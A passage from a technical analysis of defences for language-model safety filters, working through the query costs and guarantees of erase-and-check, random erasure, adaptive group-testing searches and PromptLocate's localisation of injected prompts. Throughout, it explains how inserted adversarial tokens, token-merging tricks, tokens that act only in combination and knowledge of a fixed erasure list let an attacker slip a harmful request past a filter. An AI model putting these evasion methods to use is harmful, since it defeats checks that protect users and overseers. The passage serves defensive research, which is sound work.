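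In its main experiments, *AdaptDel* sets the deletion rate for long texts to 1 − k/N, which leaves about k tokens whatever the length. Suppose a filter recognises half of all harmful prompts' shortened versions from about 50 surviving tokens. For d = 20, a prompt of 100 tokens would need about 29 million queries, but one of 1,000 tokens would need only 70. Inserted tokens lengthen the prompt and change the deletion rate, so the defender has to measure p at every rate that up to d insertions could produce. A long prompt helps only if the harmful content runs throughout. If the request is one sentence in a long innocent document, erasing 95% of the tokens will usually destroy the request.

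### When the request depends on a few words

For a request with a harmful core of c tokens, the defender can calculate a lower bound on p(b) instead of measuring it. A query keeps the whole core with probability (1 − b)^c, so it reveals the attack with probability at least

b^d (1 − b)^c.

Erasing more tokens makes it likelier that the inserted ones disappear, but also that part of the core does. To find the best balance, we take the logarithm, d ln b + c ln(1 − b), and set its derivative to zero. This gives d/b = c/(1 − b), and so

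b = d/(c + d).

The table shows the result for d = 3 and a miss probability of one in a million. The last column gives the shortest received prompt for which exhaustive search would need more queries.

| Core size c | Best erasure probability b | Queries | Time at 3 ms each | Exhaustive search needs more from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.5% | about 2,740 | 8 seconds | N = 26 |
| 10 | 23.1% | about 15,500 | 46 seconds | N = 46 |
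| 20 | 13.0% | about 102,000 | 5 minutes | N = 85 |
| 30 | 9.1% | about 321,000 | 16 minutes | N = 125 |

Random erasure therefore saves queries only when the core is a small part of the prompt, at most about a fifth to a quarter at these sizes. At N = 100, exhaustive search takes 166,751 queries, and random erasure takes fewer for cores of up to 23 tokens. With a core of 30, it needs almost twice as many queries as exhaustive search and still doesn't provide certainty. An average AdvBench prompt with three inserted tokens has about 19 tokens. Exhaustive search takes 1,160 queries at that length, fewer than random erasure needs for a core of five.

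The number of queries grows roughly as c^d when c is much larger than d. The defender doesn't need to know the core's exact size, because a search designed for ten core tokens also covers every smaller core. If the core has only five tokens, searching with b = 23.1%, the best value for ten, takes about 4,170 queries, a modest increase over the 2,740 needed with the best value for five.

For c = 5, d = 3 and N = 100, accepting a one-in-a-million risk of failure only about halves the number of queries. Fresh random erasures need about 2,740, while a random construction proves that some fixed list of 5,946 works with certainty. The gap widens with length, because the fixed list must cover more combinations of core and inserted tokens. At N = 1,000, the same construction needs about 9,650 queries, while fresh random erasures still need about 2,740.

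### Why the erasures must be fresh and secret

The guarantee holds only if the attacker must choose the prompt before the defender draws the erasures, as with random pools in group testing. The attacker may know the filter, b, T and the rest of the procedure, but not which erasures the defender will draw.

Suppose the defender draws 132 erasure sets for prompts of 100 tokens, publishes them and uses them for everyone. With d = 3 and p(b) = 0.8, the probability that any given placement of the three inserted tokens defeats the list is at most 0.9^132, or about one in 1.1 million. But there are 161,700 placements, and an attacker who knows the list can try them all offline. In the worst case, where even one surviving inserted token hides the harm, an average of about 0.15 placements work per harmful prompt, so an attacker who also tries different wordings could expect to find a successful attack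 after about seven wordings.

Lengthening the list to 245 queries would reduce the chance that any of the 161,700 placements works on a particular prompt to below one in a million. But the attacker also chooses the prompt, and the possible wordings are practically unlimited. Without an assumption such as a harmful core, there could always be a prompt for which the filter misses every erasure on a known list.

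Fresh draws also give a persistent attacker another chance with every submission. If the risk per attempt is one in a million, the chance that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is as high as 63%. It takes only about twice as many queries, 263 instead of 132, to lower the risk per attempt to one in a trillion. The defender can even publish old erasures, as long as an attacker can learn nothing about future ones from them.

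The random number generator must also be trustworthy. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) altered one bit in every 64 inside a generator, which made a related certification method misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The altered generator still passed the standard US government tests of randomness.

### When tokens split or merge

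All these calculations assume that the received prompt consists of the original tokens plus at most d others. But an attacker sends characters, which the defender's software divides into tokens. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and merges neighbouring pieces according to a fixed list of rules, so how a piece of text is divided can depend on the text next to it.

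Erasing tokens can make previously separated tokens adjacent, and these may merge when they are converted to text and tokenized again. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2 in which the tokens "th" and "e" become the single token "the". This is harmless if the defender also converts the surviving tokens to text before the filter receives them when measuring p(b). If the defender feeds tokens directly to the filter but the deployed system converts them to text first, the filter may receive different inputs in the two cases, and the measured p(b) may not apply to the deployed system.

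An attacker can cause a more serious problem by inserting something in the middle of a token, so that "film" becomes "fi", an inserted token and "lm". Kumar and colleagues point out that exhaustive erase-and-check handles this, because erasing the inserted token and joining the rest restores "film". Random erasure, however, treats the two halves separately and may keep "fi" but erase "lm", which cannot happen when it erases tokens from the original prompt. At b = 1/2, the halves are both kept or both erased only half the time, so the guaranteed chance per query falls by half, as it would with one more inserted token.

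Inserted characters can also merge with a clean token. Vieira and colleagues show that GPT-2 has single tokens for both "than" and "thanks". If an attacker adds "ks" to "than", the defender receives one token, "thanks", and erasing whole tokens cannot recover "than". This breaks the exhaustive certificate and the fixed designs as well as the random one.

Erasing whole words avoids most of these problems. Byte-pair tokens don't cross spaces, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains, so inserting a separate word leaves the other words' tokens unchanged. *CERT-ED* counts the attacker's edits in words separated by spaces, whatever tokens the classifier uses, so changing "than" to "thanks" counts as replacing a word.

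Random erasure can cover some replacements, which erase-and-check can't. Suppose the attacker replaces s words and inserts up to d others. In P itself, a query erases the s original words with probability b^s, so the probability that it does so and the filter flags the rest is at least p(b) − (1 − b^s). When a query erases the replacements instead, the same text remains. Each query therefore reveals the attack with probability at least

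b^d [p(b) − 1 + b^s],

which is also what the general bound of Huang and colleagues gives for this case. With b = 1/2 and p(b) = 0.8, changing "film" to "flim" still leaves a 30% chance per query, so 39 queries reduce the risk of a miss to one in a million. Two replaced words require 270 queries. With three, the expression is negative and the guarantee disappears, though a filter with a higher p(b), or one that tolerates heavier erasure, could cover more.

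### Sampling from erase-and-check's own list

RandEC, the uncertified variant of erase-and-check, randomly samples from the erasure sets that the exhaustive procedure would check. Kumar and colleagues tested it in suffix mode, with d = 20 and the DistilBERT filter. When they checked only the unaltered text, every attack with a 20-token suffix succeeded. When they also checked a random sample of six of the 20 shortened versions, the detection rate rose above 90%, in less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

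A sample of six of the 20 versions includes the original prompt only 30% of the time, so most detections must have come from other versions. Such a sample detects an attack 79% of the time if four of the 20 versions reveal it, and 92% of the time if six do. Since detection was above 90% at this suffix length, about six versions must have revealed the attack on average, and most of them still contained part of the suffix.

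An attacker could look for a suffix that keeps working as it gets shorter. RandEC would then depend on drawing the one version that removes the suffix completely. Fresh, secret sampling gives only a weak guarantee. If the filter recognises the prompt on its own, checking 30% of the list catches the attack at least 30% of the time. To cut the chance of a miss to one in a million, RandEC would have to check almost the whole list.

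In infusion mode, with N = 100 and d = 3, a random sample of 132 of the listed erasures has only a 0.08% chance of including the right one. If 132 queries instead each erase a random selection of about half the prompt, and p(1/2) is 0.8, the chance of missing the attack is at most one in a million. Each of these queries has a one-in-eight chance of removing all three inserted tokens, wherever they are, but it also removes about half of the request.

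## Does choosing each query after seeing the last answer help?

In both the fixed and the random searches, the defender can choose every query before seeing any answers. Waiting for each answer before choosing the next query saves many tests in standard group testing. With a safety filter, it doesn't help the defender rule out an attack, but once the filter has flagged one shortened version of a prompt, an adaptive search can locate the inserted tokens in a few dozen queries.

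### Ruling out an attack

On an innocent prompt, the filter normally answers "safe" to every query, so the defender has no reason to depart from a list of queries chosen in advance.

1. Before the first query, the received prompt may be innocent or may contain up to d inserted tokens in any positions. An adaptive strategy has to start with some query, Q₁.
2. If the answer is "safe", the strategy prescribes a query Q₂. If that answer is also "safe", it prescribes Q₃, and so on. An unbroken run of "safe" answers therefore always leads through the same list, Q₁ to Q_T, and the strategy then passes the prompt.
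3. Suppose the filter answers "safe" to every query on this list for some attack within the limit. The defender then sees exactly what an innocent prompt would produce, and passes the attack.
4. For a certificate, at least one query on the list must therefore come back "harmful" for every attack within the limit. But then the defender could send the whole list at once and reject the prompt if any answer is "harmful".

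In the worst case, which is an ordinary innocent prompt, the best adaptive strategy needs as many queries as the best fixed design, so the same minimums apply. For a 100-token prompt with three inserted tokens, an adaptive defender needs at least 110 queries if the filter's deletion tolerance is 19, and at least 191 if the defender knows only that the request has a harmful core of five tokens. If the defender knows only that the filter recognises the complete harmful prompt, all 166,751 queries are necessary.

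The same holds for random strategies. Once the defender has made all the random draws, the strategy is an ordinary adaptive one with its own all-safe list. The defender can therefore make the draws first and send the resulting list all at once, with the same chance of missing an attack.

The defender can still choose a good order for the queries. Starting with versions of the prompt that leave out the oddest-looking words may expose an attack sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of queries needed for a harmless prompt.

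*An Almost Optimal Algorithm for Generalized Threshold Group Testing with Inhibitors* (Chen and De Bonis, 2011) gives a version of this argument for group testing with inhibitors. Suppose every test that includes a certain item also includes at least one of r others. An adversary can make that item the only defective and the r others inhibitors. Every test is then negative, just as it would be with no defectives. To establish whether there are any defectives, an algorithm's tests must therefore form an r-disjunct design, even if it chooses them one at a time.

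For prompts, this corresponds to a harmful core of one token, such as a banned word. If up to three of 100 tokens were inserted, even an adaptive defender needs at least 18 queries to rule out an attack, and the 44-pool design is sufficient to do so. With nine or more inserted tokens, no strategy uses fewer queries than querying each token by itself.

The same bound helps explain the test counts that Hwang and Liu (2003) report in *Error-Tolerant Pooling Designs with Inhibitors* for two earlier sequential algorithms. With at most h defectives and d inhibitors among n items, a randomised algorithm by Farach and colleagues takes on the order of (h + d) log n tests, and a deterministic one by De Bonis and Vaccaro takes on the order of (h + d²) log n. Most of the d² term arises because the deterministic algorithm has to guarantee a first positive result, whereas the randomised one can keep testing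 random pools until one is positive. With one defective and three inhibitors, about 10.5% of suitably sized random pools are positive, so the first positive result takes nine or ten pools on average, but if there is no defective, no pool will be positive.

### Following the filter's confidence scores

The all-safe argument assumes the filter returns only a verdict. Many filters also return a confidence score, which can differ between queries even when every verdict is "safe". If erasing one word raises the harmful score from 2% to 30%, the defender has a hint about what to erase next.

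GreedyEC, an uncertified variant of erase-and-check proposed by Kumar and colleagues, uses the filter's scores to choose what to check next. It first runs the filter on the full prompt. If the filter doesn't flag it, GreedyEC scores every version of the prompt with one token erased, keeps the one with the highest harmful score, and repeats the process on that version. It rejects the prompt as soon as the harmful score exceeds the safe score, and passes it if that doesn't happen within a set number of rounds.

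In the original tests, optimised suffixes of 12 tokens reduced the DistilBERT filter's detection rate to zero. Nine rounds of GreedyEC raised detection to over 94% for suffixes of up to 20 tokens. GreedyEC wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe prompts and took less than 0.06 seconds per prompt on average.

Nine rounds take far more than nine queries because each round scores the removal of every remaining token. A typical harmful prompt of 16 tokens with a 20-token suffix takes up to 289 queries, and a prompt of 100 tokens takes up to 865. At three milliseconds per query, a single round on 36 tokens would already take about a tenth of a second, so the implementation probably scores many versions in a batch.

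GreedyEC is a poor choice against suffix attacks, because certified erase-and-check needs only 21 queries to cover every suffix of up to 20 tokens. GreedyEC makes more sense when the attacker can scatter tokens or when the defender doesn't know the attack mode, since it uses the same procedure for every mode. But the 94% figure comes only from suffix attacks.

Nine rounds erase at most nine tokens, so whenever GreedyEC detected a 20-token suffix, at least 11 of its tokens remained. The suffixes evidently stopped working well before they were fully erased, which is further evidence against full inhibition in attacks of this type.

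An attacker who knows about GreedyEC can try to remove the hints. Suppose "teapot" and "violet" are each enough to hide the request for the film's ending. Erasing either one leaves the other, so the score may barely change, and GreedyEC may erase a clean word instead. In the extreme case, a filter could give every text except the original prompt P a harmful score of 1%. Its scores would contain no hints, and the all-safe argument would still apply.

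A certificate based on scores would therefore need an assumption about how the scores behave. For example, if erasing an inserted token always raised the harmful score more than erasing a clean one, the greedy search would remove up to three inserted tokens from a 100-token prompt in at most 1 + 100 + 99 + 98 = 298 queries. Nobody appears to have shown that any safety filter has this property. Running more rounds doesn't provide a certificate either. Kumar and colleagues point out that RandEC approaches the certified procedure as its sample grows, but GreedyEC may not approach it as the number of rounds grows.

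More rounds also increase the risk of false alarms, because GreedyEC chooses each deletion to make the text seem as harmful as possible. It would probably erase "not" from "Do not tell me how the film ends" in the first round and reject a harmless request to avoid spoilers.

A third variant, GradEC, gives each token a weight between 0 (erased) and 1 (kept), and adjusts all the weights together to move the filter's output toward "harmful". It requires access to the filter's internal calculations and provides no certificate.

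### Locating the tokens after a harmful answer

A defender who only wants to block an attack can stop at the first "harmful" answer. Locating the inserted tokens has other uses, such as showing a reviewer the original request or collecting attack strings to train a better filter.

Binary splitting failed on "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet" because its small pools no longer contained a request. A harmful answer solves this problem. Suppose the filter flags "how the film ends". The defender keeps these four words in every later query and adds back some of the others:

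1. Add "Tell me". The filter flags "Tell me how the film ends", so both words are clean.
2. Add "teapot" to those six words. The filter answers "safe", so "teapot" is an inserted token.
3. Leave out "teapot" and add "violet". The filter again answers "safe", so "violet" is an inserted token too.

The retained set from the harmful answer works as a base. With the base in the text, a query no longer comes back "safe" merely because the request is missing. The verdict depends only on whether the added group contains an inserted token, exactly as in Dorfman's blood test. This reasoning uses these assumptions:

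- The filter's answers are repeatable, and the received prompt really is a harmful prompt with inserted tokens.
- Inhibition holds, so a harmful answer proves that every token in the query is clean.
- Clean-token monotonicity holds, so a "safe" answer proves that the added group contains an inserted token.

Suppose a prompt of 100 tokens includes three inserted ones, and the filter flags a version that retains 50. The other 50 must include all three inserted tokens. The defender uses the retained tokens as a base and applies binary splitting to the rest, adding each pool to the base to test it. Any half that proves clean joins the base. The group under suspicion shrinks from 50 tokens to 25, and then to at most 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so six queries locate one inserted token.

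The defender then queries the whole prompt without that token. The answer is "safe" because two inserted tokens remain, and another six queries locate one of them. After finding the third token, the defender queries the remaining 97, and the answer "harmful" confirms that the search is finished. The search takes at most 3 × 6 + 3 = 21 queries. No method could guarantee success with fewer than 15, because there are 20,875 ways to choose between one and three tokens out of 50.

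If the harmful query erased u tokens, locating d inserted ones takes at most about d log₂ u + 2d queries. Since u is less than N, the total is on the order of d log₂ N.

Chen and De Bonis use the same technique in their Find procedure. It starts with a set that tests positive, adds half of the other items, and either narrows the search to that half or keeps that half in the set. They use it to divide a population so that inhibitors can no longer hide the defectives, but it also identifies an inhibitor, which is the last item left to add.

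The table compares the number of queries needed to rule out an attack with the additional number needed to locate three inserted tokens in a prompt of 100. The counts for innocent prompts include one query on the unaltered text. Each row assumes that the filter meets the condition its search depends on.

| Search for a harmful answer | Tokens erased per query | Queries on an innocent prompt | Extra queries to locate |
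|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, smallest sets first | Up to 3 | 166,751 | 0 |
| Fixed design | 20 | 167 | 18 |
| Fixed design | 50 | 16 | 21 |
| Random, p(1/2) = 0.8 | About 50 | 133 | About 21 |
| Random, core of five tokens | About 38 | About 2,740 | About 21 |

The exhaustive search needs no extra queries to locate the inserted tokens because, under inhibition, the first version that the filter flags is the one that leaves out exactly those tokens. With a safety filter, unlike in the standard model, ruling out an attack usually takes more queries than locating the tokens. The defender has to rule out an attack for every innocent prompt, but has to locate tokens only after a harmful answer. An attacked prompt can therefore take fewer queries than an innocent one. In the random search with p(1/2) = 0.8, each query has at least a 10% chance of revealing the attack, so the first harmful answer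 takes ten queries or fewer on average, and locating the tokens takes about 21 more.

Once the defender has a base, they can use any standard design to locate the tokens instead of searching one query at a time. For the 50 erased tokens, a smaller version of the 44-pool design covers 49 with four rounds of seven pools. Adding the remaining token to the base by itself takes one more query, so 29 queries can run in parallel instead of up to 21 in sequence. The parallel version is probably faster on hardware that processes queries in batches, and the defender has to wait for answers only once, between the harmful verdict and the second batch.

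### When the search gets it wrong

Inserted tokens may hide the harm only in combination. Suppose "teapot" and "violet" make the filter answer "safe" only when both are present. The defender adds "teapot" to "Tell me how the film ends", and the filter still flags the text, so the search treats "teapot" as clean. Adding "violet" then changes the answer to "safe", so the search correctly identifies "violet" as inserted. The final query, on "Tell me how the film ends teapot", returns "harmful", and the search ends with "teapot" still in the text. If the defender had added "violet" first, the search would have found only "teapot".

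If hiding the harm takes m inserted tokens, and any m of them will do, the search leaves m − 1 in place. The filter flags the remaining text, so the defender has caught the attack but has not recovered the original prompt. The confirming query does not detect the leftover tokens.

If any two inserted tokens hide the harm and no single one does, the defender can find the inserted token that the search missed. The defender puts one located token back, then erases each of the other tokens in turn. Erasing a clean token leaves two inserted tokens, so the answer is "safe", while erasing the missed token leaves only one, so the answer is "harmful". If three of 100 tokens are inserted and the search locates two, finding the third takes up to 98 more queries. This method can fail too if only some pairs hide the harm or if the order of the tokens matters.

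Software engineers face a related complication when two parts of an input can each cause a failure independently. Tao and Xue list "unambiguity", meaning that only one specific part causes the failure, among the core assumptions of delta debugging. Two nonsense words that can each hide the harm violate this assumption. The search for inserted tokens can handle that case, because it removes each token it finds and starts another round. It has difficulty when neither word has an effect without the other.

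When clean-token monotonicity fails, the defender can blame a word the attacker did not insert. Suppose an attacker adds "teapot" to the end of "Do not hold back, tell me how the film ends", and the filter flags "tell me how the film ends". Adding "Do not" to this base turns it into a request to avoid spoilers, so the filter labels it "safe". Adding only "Do" leaves the text harmful, so the search identifies "not" as the inserted token. A defender who allows for only one inserted token would stop there. The confirming query, which erases "not" but keeps "teapot", reveals the mistake because the filter still labels the text "safe".

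Even a correct search can't prove that there was an attack. It would report "festival" as an inserted token in the innocent question "Tell me how the film festival ends". An attacker could produce the same text by inserting "festival" into the forbidden request "Tell me how the film ends", so no choice of queries can distinguish the two cases.

### Binary search for injected instructions

*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an adaptive search of this general kind for a different attack, prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will process, such as a web page or a product review. After a detector flags the material, *PromptLocate* searches it to find the injected text.

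PromptLocate first splits the text into segments. It compares the numerical representations of neighbouring words within each sentence and starts a new segment wherever their similarity falls below a threshold. In tests with injected text at random positions, this produced an average of 7.5 segments per sample, with about 11 words in each.

The search then relies on an oracle, Jia and colleagues' term for a detector that classifies segments as well as whole documents. They built it by adding 500 clean and 500 contaminated segments to the training data of an existing detector, DataSentinel. DataSentinel tells a language model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the reply, the text has probably diverted the model, so the detector labels the text contaminated.

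PromptLocate looks for the shortest opening stretch of the document that the oracle flags. With eight segments, it tests the first four together. If the oracle flags them, it tests the first two; if not, it tests the first six. After three queries it has found the segment at which the verdict changes. It removes that segment and repeats the search until the oracle labels the remaining text clean.

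The oracle responds to instructions, so it can miss injected data, such as a sentence that the attacker wants the model to process. A separate step looks for this data after each instruction found. It uses GPT-2, a small language model, to estimate whether including the suspect segments makes the following text less probable.

OpenPromptInjection, one of the two benchmarks used in the main tests, combines seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, into 49 pairs of intended and injected tasks, with 4,900 contaminated samples for each of seven attacks. ROUGE-L measures accuracy by comparing the word sequences of the true and located text, and equals 1 for a perfect match. PromptLocate scored between 0.94 and 0.98. Methods that instead measure each segment's influence on the model's response scored at most 0.78.

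On AgentDojo, which tests agents that use tools, PromptLocate's scores with GPT-4o as the agent's model ranged from 0.81 for Slack messaging tasks to 0.96 for banking tasks. Some injected text remained in the Slack tasks, but removing what PromptLocate found reduced the attack's success rate from 92% to 5%. Eight attacks that Jia and colleagues designed to mislead PromptLocate lowered its ROUGE-L score to between 0.86 and 0.96.

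They also measured how much grouping contributed by comparing it with testing each segment separately. The table lists ROUGE-L scores for three detectors. Known-answer detection is the simplest because it uses the secret-key test with a language model that has no special training.

| Detector | Text at the end, separate | Text at the end, grouped | Random position, separate | Random position, grouped |
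|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Adapted DataSentinel | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Grouping helped most with the standard DataSentinel, which classified whole documents well but missed 81% of contaminated segments when tested on them individually. The adapted version gained little because it already performed well on separate segments. Grouping slightly worsened the results of the weakest detector. Jia and colleagues suggest that joining segments adds noise that causes errors in a less accurate detector. A binary search is also sensitive to errors, because one wrong result sends it to the wrong half of the text.

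Grouping improved accuracy here but did not reduce the number of queries. When two of eight segments are contaminated, the search takes about nine queries, including the checks between rounds, while testing each segment separately takes eight. Binary search saves more on longer texts. When the length rose from 76 words to 356, the running time only roughly doubled, from 10 seconds to 22.

Jia and colleagues also tested a case that resembles tokens that work only in combination. They split one injected prompt across three consecutive product reviews and mixed them with seven genuine ones. When the adapted detector judged each review separately, it missed 32% of the contaminated reviews in one attack and 64% in another, and wrongly flagged 44% and 68% of the genuine ones. With the full method, the miss rates fell to 2% and 4%, and the false alarm rates to 1% or less. Removing the review that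 completes an instruction could make the rest look clean and end the search too early, just as the search for inserted tokens can stop with "teapot" still in the text. The low miss rates suggest that this rarely happened here.

A defender can't use PromptLocate unchanged to find tokens that fool a safety filter, because its search starts from a document that the detector has flagged. Injected instructions trigger the detector, but adversarial tokens make the filter label a harmful prompt "safe". The filter labels "Tell me how the film ends teapot violet" as "safe", so PromptLocate's search would never start. If the defender ran it anyway with the safety filter as the oracle, it would test the first four words, then the first six, then the first five, and pick out "ends", the word that completes the forbidden request, instead of "teapot" or "violet".

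The same difference affects a test in which Jia and colleagues inserted jailbreak prompts into clean text. PromptLocate scored 0.96 on the prompts made with GCG, the optimisation method that also produced the suffixes in the GreedyEC tests. But it was locating the entire jailbreak prompt within clean text, not the gibberish within a harmful request.

*Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes an alternative that avoids searching over subsets and making repeated queries. A trained detector classifies every token as injected or not, and the system deletes the flagged tokens and converts the rest back to text. The result depends on the detector classifying individual tokens correctly. PromptLocate also depends on its detector. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that evades the detector also evades the search, and they leave methods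 with provable guarantees to future work.

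## What do wrong filter answers do to the guarantee?

Every search for inserted tokens, including PromptLocate, depends on the accuracy of its filter. A search that sends the filter hundreds of damaged texts will get some wrong answers. A miss can let an attack through, and a false alarm can block an innocent user. Whether repeating a query can correct these errors depends on what causes them.

### When asking again helps

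Filters that answer partly at random, such as Llama 2, may flag a text once and pass it the next time. If such errors are independent, the defender can send the same text several times and take the majority verdict. *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing via Noisy Binary Search* (2021) gives a standard bound. If each answer is wrong with probability ρ, which must be below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most δ after

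ln(1/δ) / D repeats, where D = ½ ln[1/(4ρ(1 − ρ))].

Repetition adds many queries to an exhaustive search, because the defender doesn't know which of the 166,751 queries matters and has to repeat them all. With ρ = 10%, the bound requires 33 repeats of each query, or 5.5 million in total, to keep the chance of any false alarm on an innocent prompt below 1%.

The benefit of repeating the filter is also hard to predict. Kumar and colleagues estimated Llama 2's 92% detection rate by averaging its answers over 60,000 samples. That average doesn't show whether the filter misses each harmful prompt 8% of the time, in which case a second try would reduce the misses to 0.64%, or always misses the same 8% of prompts, in which case more tries wouldn't help.

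DistilBERT always gives the same answer to the same text, so its errors are persistent. According to *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018), if errors were independent each time, a program could almost always sort a list of n items correctly by repeating each comparison on the order of log n times. With persistent errors, repeating comparisons doesn't help, and perfect sorting is impossible. But Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, show that a program can still place every item within about log n positions of where it belongs if fewer than a quarter of comparisons are wrong. It has to combine different comparisons instead of repeating the same ones.

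A defender can do the same with different erasures. Suppose a deterministic filter recognises 80% of the half-erased versions of a harmful prompt and always misses the other 20%. Each new random erasure produces one of these versions, so the filter has an 80% chance of detecting it regardless of earlier results. Random search therefore works even when the filter's errors are persistent, and the measured p(b), which is the filter's detection rate on randomly shortened versions of a harmful prompt, already includes those errors. Exhaustive erase-and-check has only one query that is certain to restore the original prompt, so a persistent miss on that query removes the certificate.

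The filter also becomes less accurate as a query erases more of the request, so its answers are less reliable when few tokens remain. In blood testing, by contrast, larger pools are less reliable because they dilute an infected sample. Bui, Kojima and colleagues (2018) model this dilution in *Efficient Decoding Schemes for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* by letting the error rate depend on the number of items in the pool.

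Repeating a query doesn't restore the words erased from it, and a majority vote can make a wrong answer more likely. If a filter's answers vary randomly and it flags a harmful request with missing words only 40% of the time, a majority vote over 15 independent answers flags it only 21% of the time. The defender then needs a threshold lower than a majority, or queries that erase fewer words.

| Source of error | Does repeating the same query help? | What else can help |
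|---|---|---|
| Independent random errors | Yes | Fresh erasures |
| Too much of the request erased | Only against the random part | Erasing less, or erasing different tokens |
| Persistent errors | No | Different erasures |
| Errors chosen by an attacker | No, if the filter is deterministic | Queries that erase every inserted token |

With a filter that answers at random, repeats reduce the attacker's luck but not a bias that the inserted tokens have created.

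### What the attacker can still influence

Once a query has erased every inserted token, the filter sees only words from the original harmful prompt. The attacker chose those words but has no other control over the text, unless the erasures come from a fixed list that the attacker has read. In that case, the attacker can also influence which clean words are erased. For example, the attacker might insert "teapot" and "violet" at positions where every query that erases both also erases the clean word "film". Fresh, secret erasures remove this influence because the draws for clean tokens don't depend on where the attacker put the inserted tokens.

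The attacker controls the answers to queries that still contain inserted tokens. The certificates already assume that all these answers are "safe", so this control does not weaken the guarantee further when the defender is ruling out an attack.

Wrong filter answers matter for locating adversarial tokens because the search treats a "harmful" answer as proof that every token in the text is clean. An attacker can exploit this by choosing tokens that hide the harm only in combination.

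Kumar and colleagues do not certify safe prompts against manipulation, because they consider a user unlikely to try to make a safe prompt look harmful. That is reasonable for text that users write themselves. It is less convincing when a system also filters web pages or emails, since whoever wrote them may want them rejected.

### How false alarms add up

Erase-and-check rejects a prompt after a single harmful answer, so every additional query is another chance for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags each shortened version of an innocent prompt with probability f, and the errors are independent, then T queries produce at least one false alarm with probability

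1 − (1 − f)^T.

Without independence, the probability is at most fT, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The table uses f = 1 in 10,000.

| Search for up to three inserted tokens, N = 100 | Queries | False alarm, independent errors | Upper limit in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design, 50 tokens erased | 16 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| Random, p(1/2) = 0.8 | 132 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
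| Fixed design, 20 tokens erased | 167 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Random, core of five tokens | 2,740 | 24% | 27% |
| Exhaustive | 166,751 | Almost certain | 100% |

If f stays the same, fewer queries thus make the search both faster and more accurate on innocent prompts. To keep false alarms below 1%, the exhaustive search would need a filter that wrongly flags only about one shortened text in 17 million. Kumar and colleagues say that Llama 2's accuracy on safe prompts fell faster in insertion mode than in suffix mode because insertion mode requires more checks. Their implementation also flags a text whenever Llama 2's reply lacks a phrase such as "Not harmful", so it treats a garbled reply as a verdict of "harmful".

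DistilBERT did far better. With d = 6, it wrongly rejected one of 120 safe prompts, at several thousand queries for a prompt of average length. If its errors were independent, its error rate would be very roughly one in 770,000 queries. Training on erased safe prompts probably helped. But errors may also cluster, with the filter flagging many versions of a few prompts and no versions of most others.

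For the same average f, the search wrongly rejects fewer innocent prompts when the filter's false alarms cluster on a few of them. Suppose the filter flags every version of one innocent prompt in 10,000 and no version of the others. The average f is one in 10,000, and the search wrongly rejects only one innocent prompt in 10,000, however many queries it makes. For a given average f, wrongful rejections are most common when every innocent prompt has the same rate. With fresh random erasures, the independent formula therefore gives an upper limit on the share of innocent prompts wrongly rejected, even for a deterministic filter.

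*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes classifiers that protect a language model in live use, reports that the previous version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computation. According to the paper, these figures made that version less practical to deploy, and the new one raises far fewer false alarms and adds much less computation. Some of the refusals were presumably correct, so the previous version wrongly refused at most 0.38% of traffic, or 38 in 10,000, compared with f = 1 in 10,000.

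If a filter wrongly flagged 0.38% of shortened texts, 132 independent queries would reject about 40% of innocent prompts. The real figure could be higher or lower, because developers measure these rates on complete messages, and a filter may flag fragments more or less often. A defender would have to measure f on randomly shortened innocent prompts and p(b) on randomly shortened harmful ones.

### Requiring several harmful answers

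The defender can allow for false alarms by counting harmful answers and rejecting the prompt only if there are at least t of them. Consider a random search that erases each token with probability b. In an attacked prompt, each query returns "harmful" with probability at least

a = b^d p(b),

the bound derived earlier for random erasures. In an innocent prompt, each query does so with probability f. After T queries, the expected counts are at least aT for the attack and fT for the innocent prompt. If f is below a, the defender can set the threshold between the two, and both kinds of error become exponentially rarer as T grows.

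If f is equal to a or higher, no threshold works. An attack that only just meets the bound then produces no more harmful answers, on average, than the innocent prompt does. Any threshold low enough to catch this attack reliably rejects the innocent prompt at least as often. The condition for separating them is therefore

f < b^d p(b).

With b = 1/2 and p(b) = 0.8, the limit is 0.1 for d = 3 but about 0.0008 for d = 10. A filter that wrongly flags one fragment in 1,000 can support the search for d = 3 but not for d = 10.

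The table shows how much computation the threshold requires for d = 3 if the defender accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a miss and wants to reject at most one harmless prompt in 1,000.

| False-alarm rate per query, f | Harmful answers required, t | Queries needed, T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 132 |
| 0.01% | 2 | 159 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 183 |
| 0.38% | 6 | 244 |
| 1% | 11 | 332 |
| 5% | About 115 | About 1,700 |
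| 10% or more | None works | None is enough |

At f = 0.01%, requiring a second harmful answer adds only 27 queries and reduces false alarms from 1.3% to about one in 8,000. At the 0.38% rate, requiring six harmful answers reduces them from about 40% to one in 2,500. The number of queries rises steeply only near the limit, where halving the gap between f and a roughly quadruples it.

A search needs a higher threshold when each query is less likely to reveal the attack. For a harmful core of five tokens and f = 0.01%, a threshold of one harmful answer from 2,740 queries gives a false-alarm rate of 24%. Reducing that rate to 0.1% takes a threshold of four and about 4,250 queries. For d = 10 with p(1/2) = 0.8, meeting the same standard takes a threshold of 14 and about 51,000 queries. If the filter raised no false alarms, a threshold of one and 17,700 queries would be enough.

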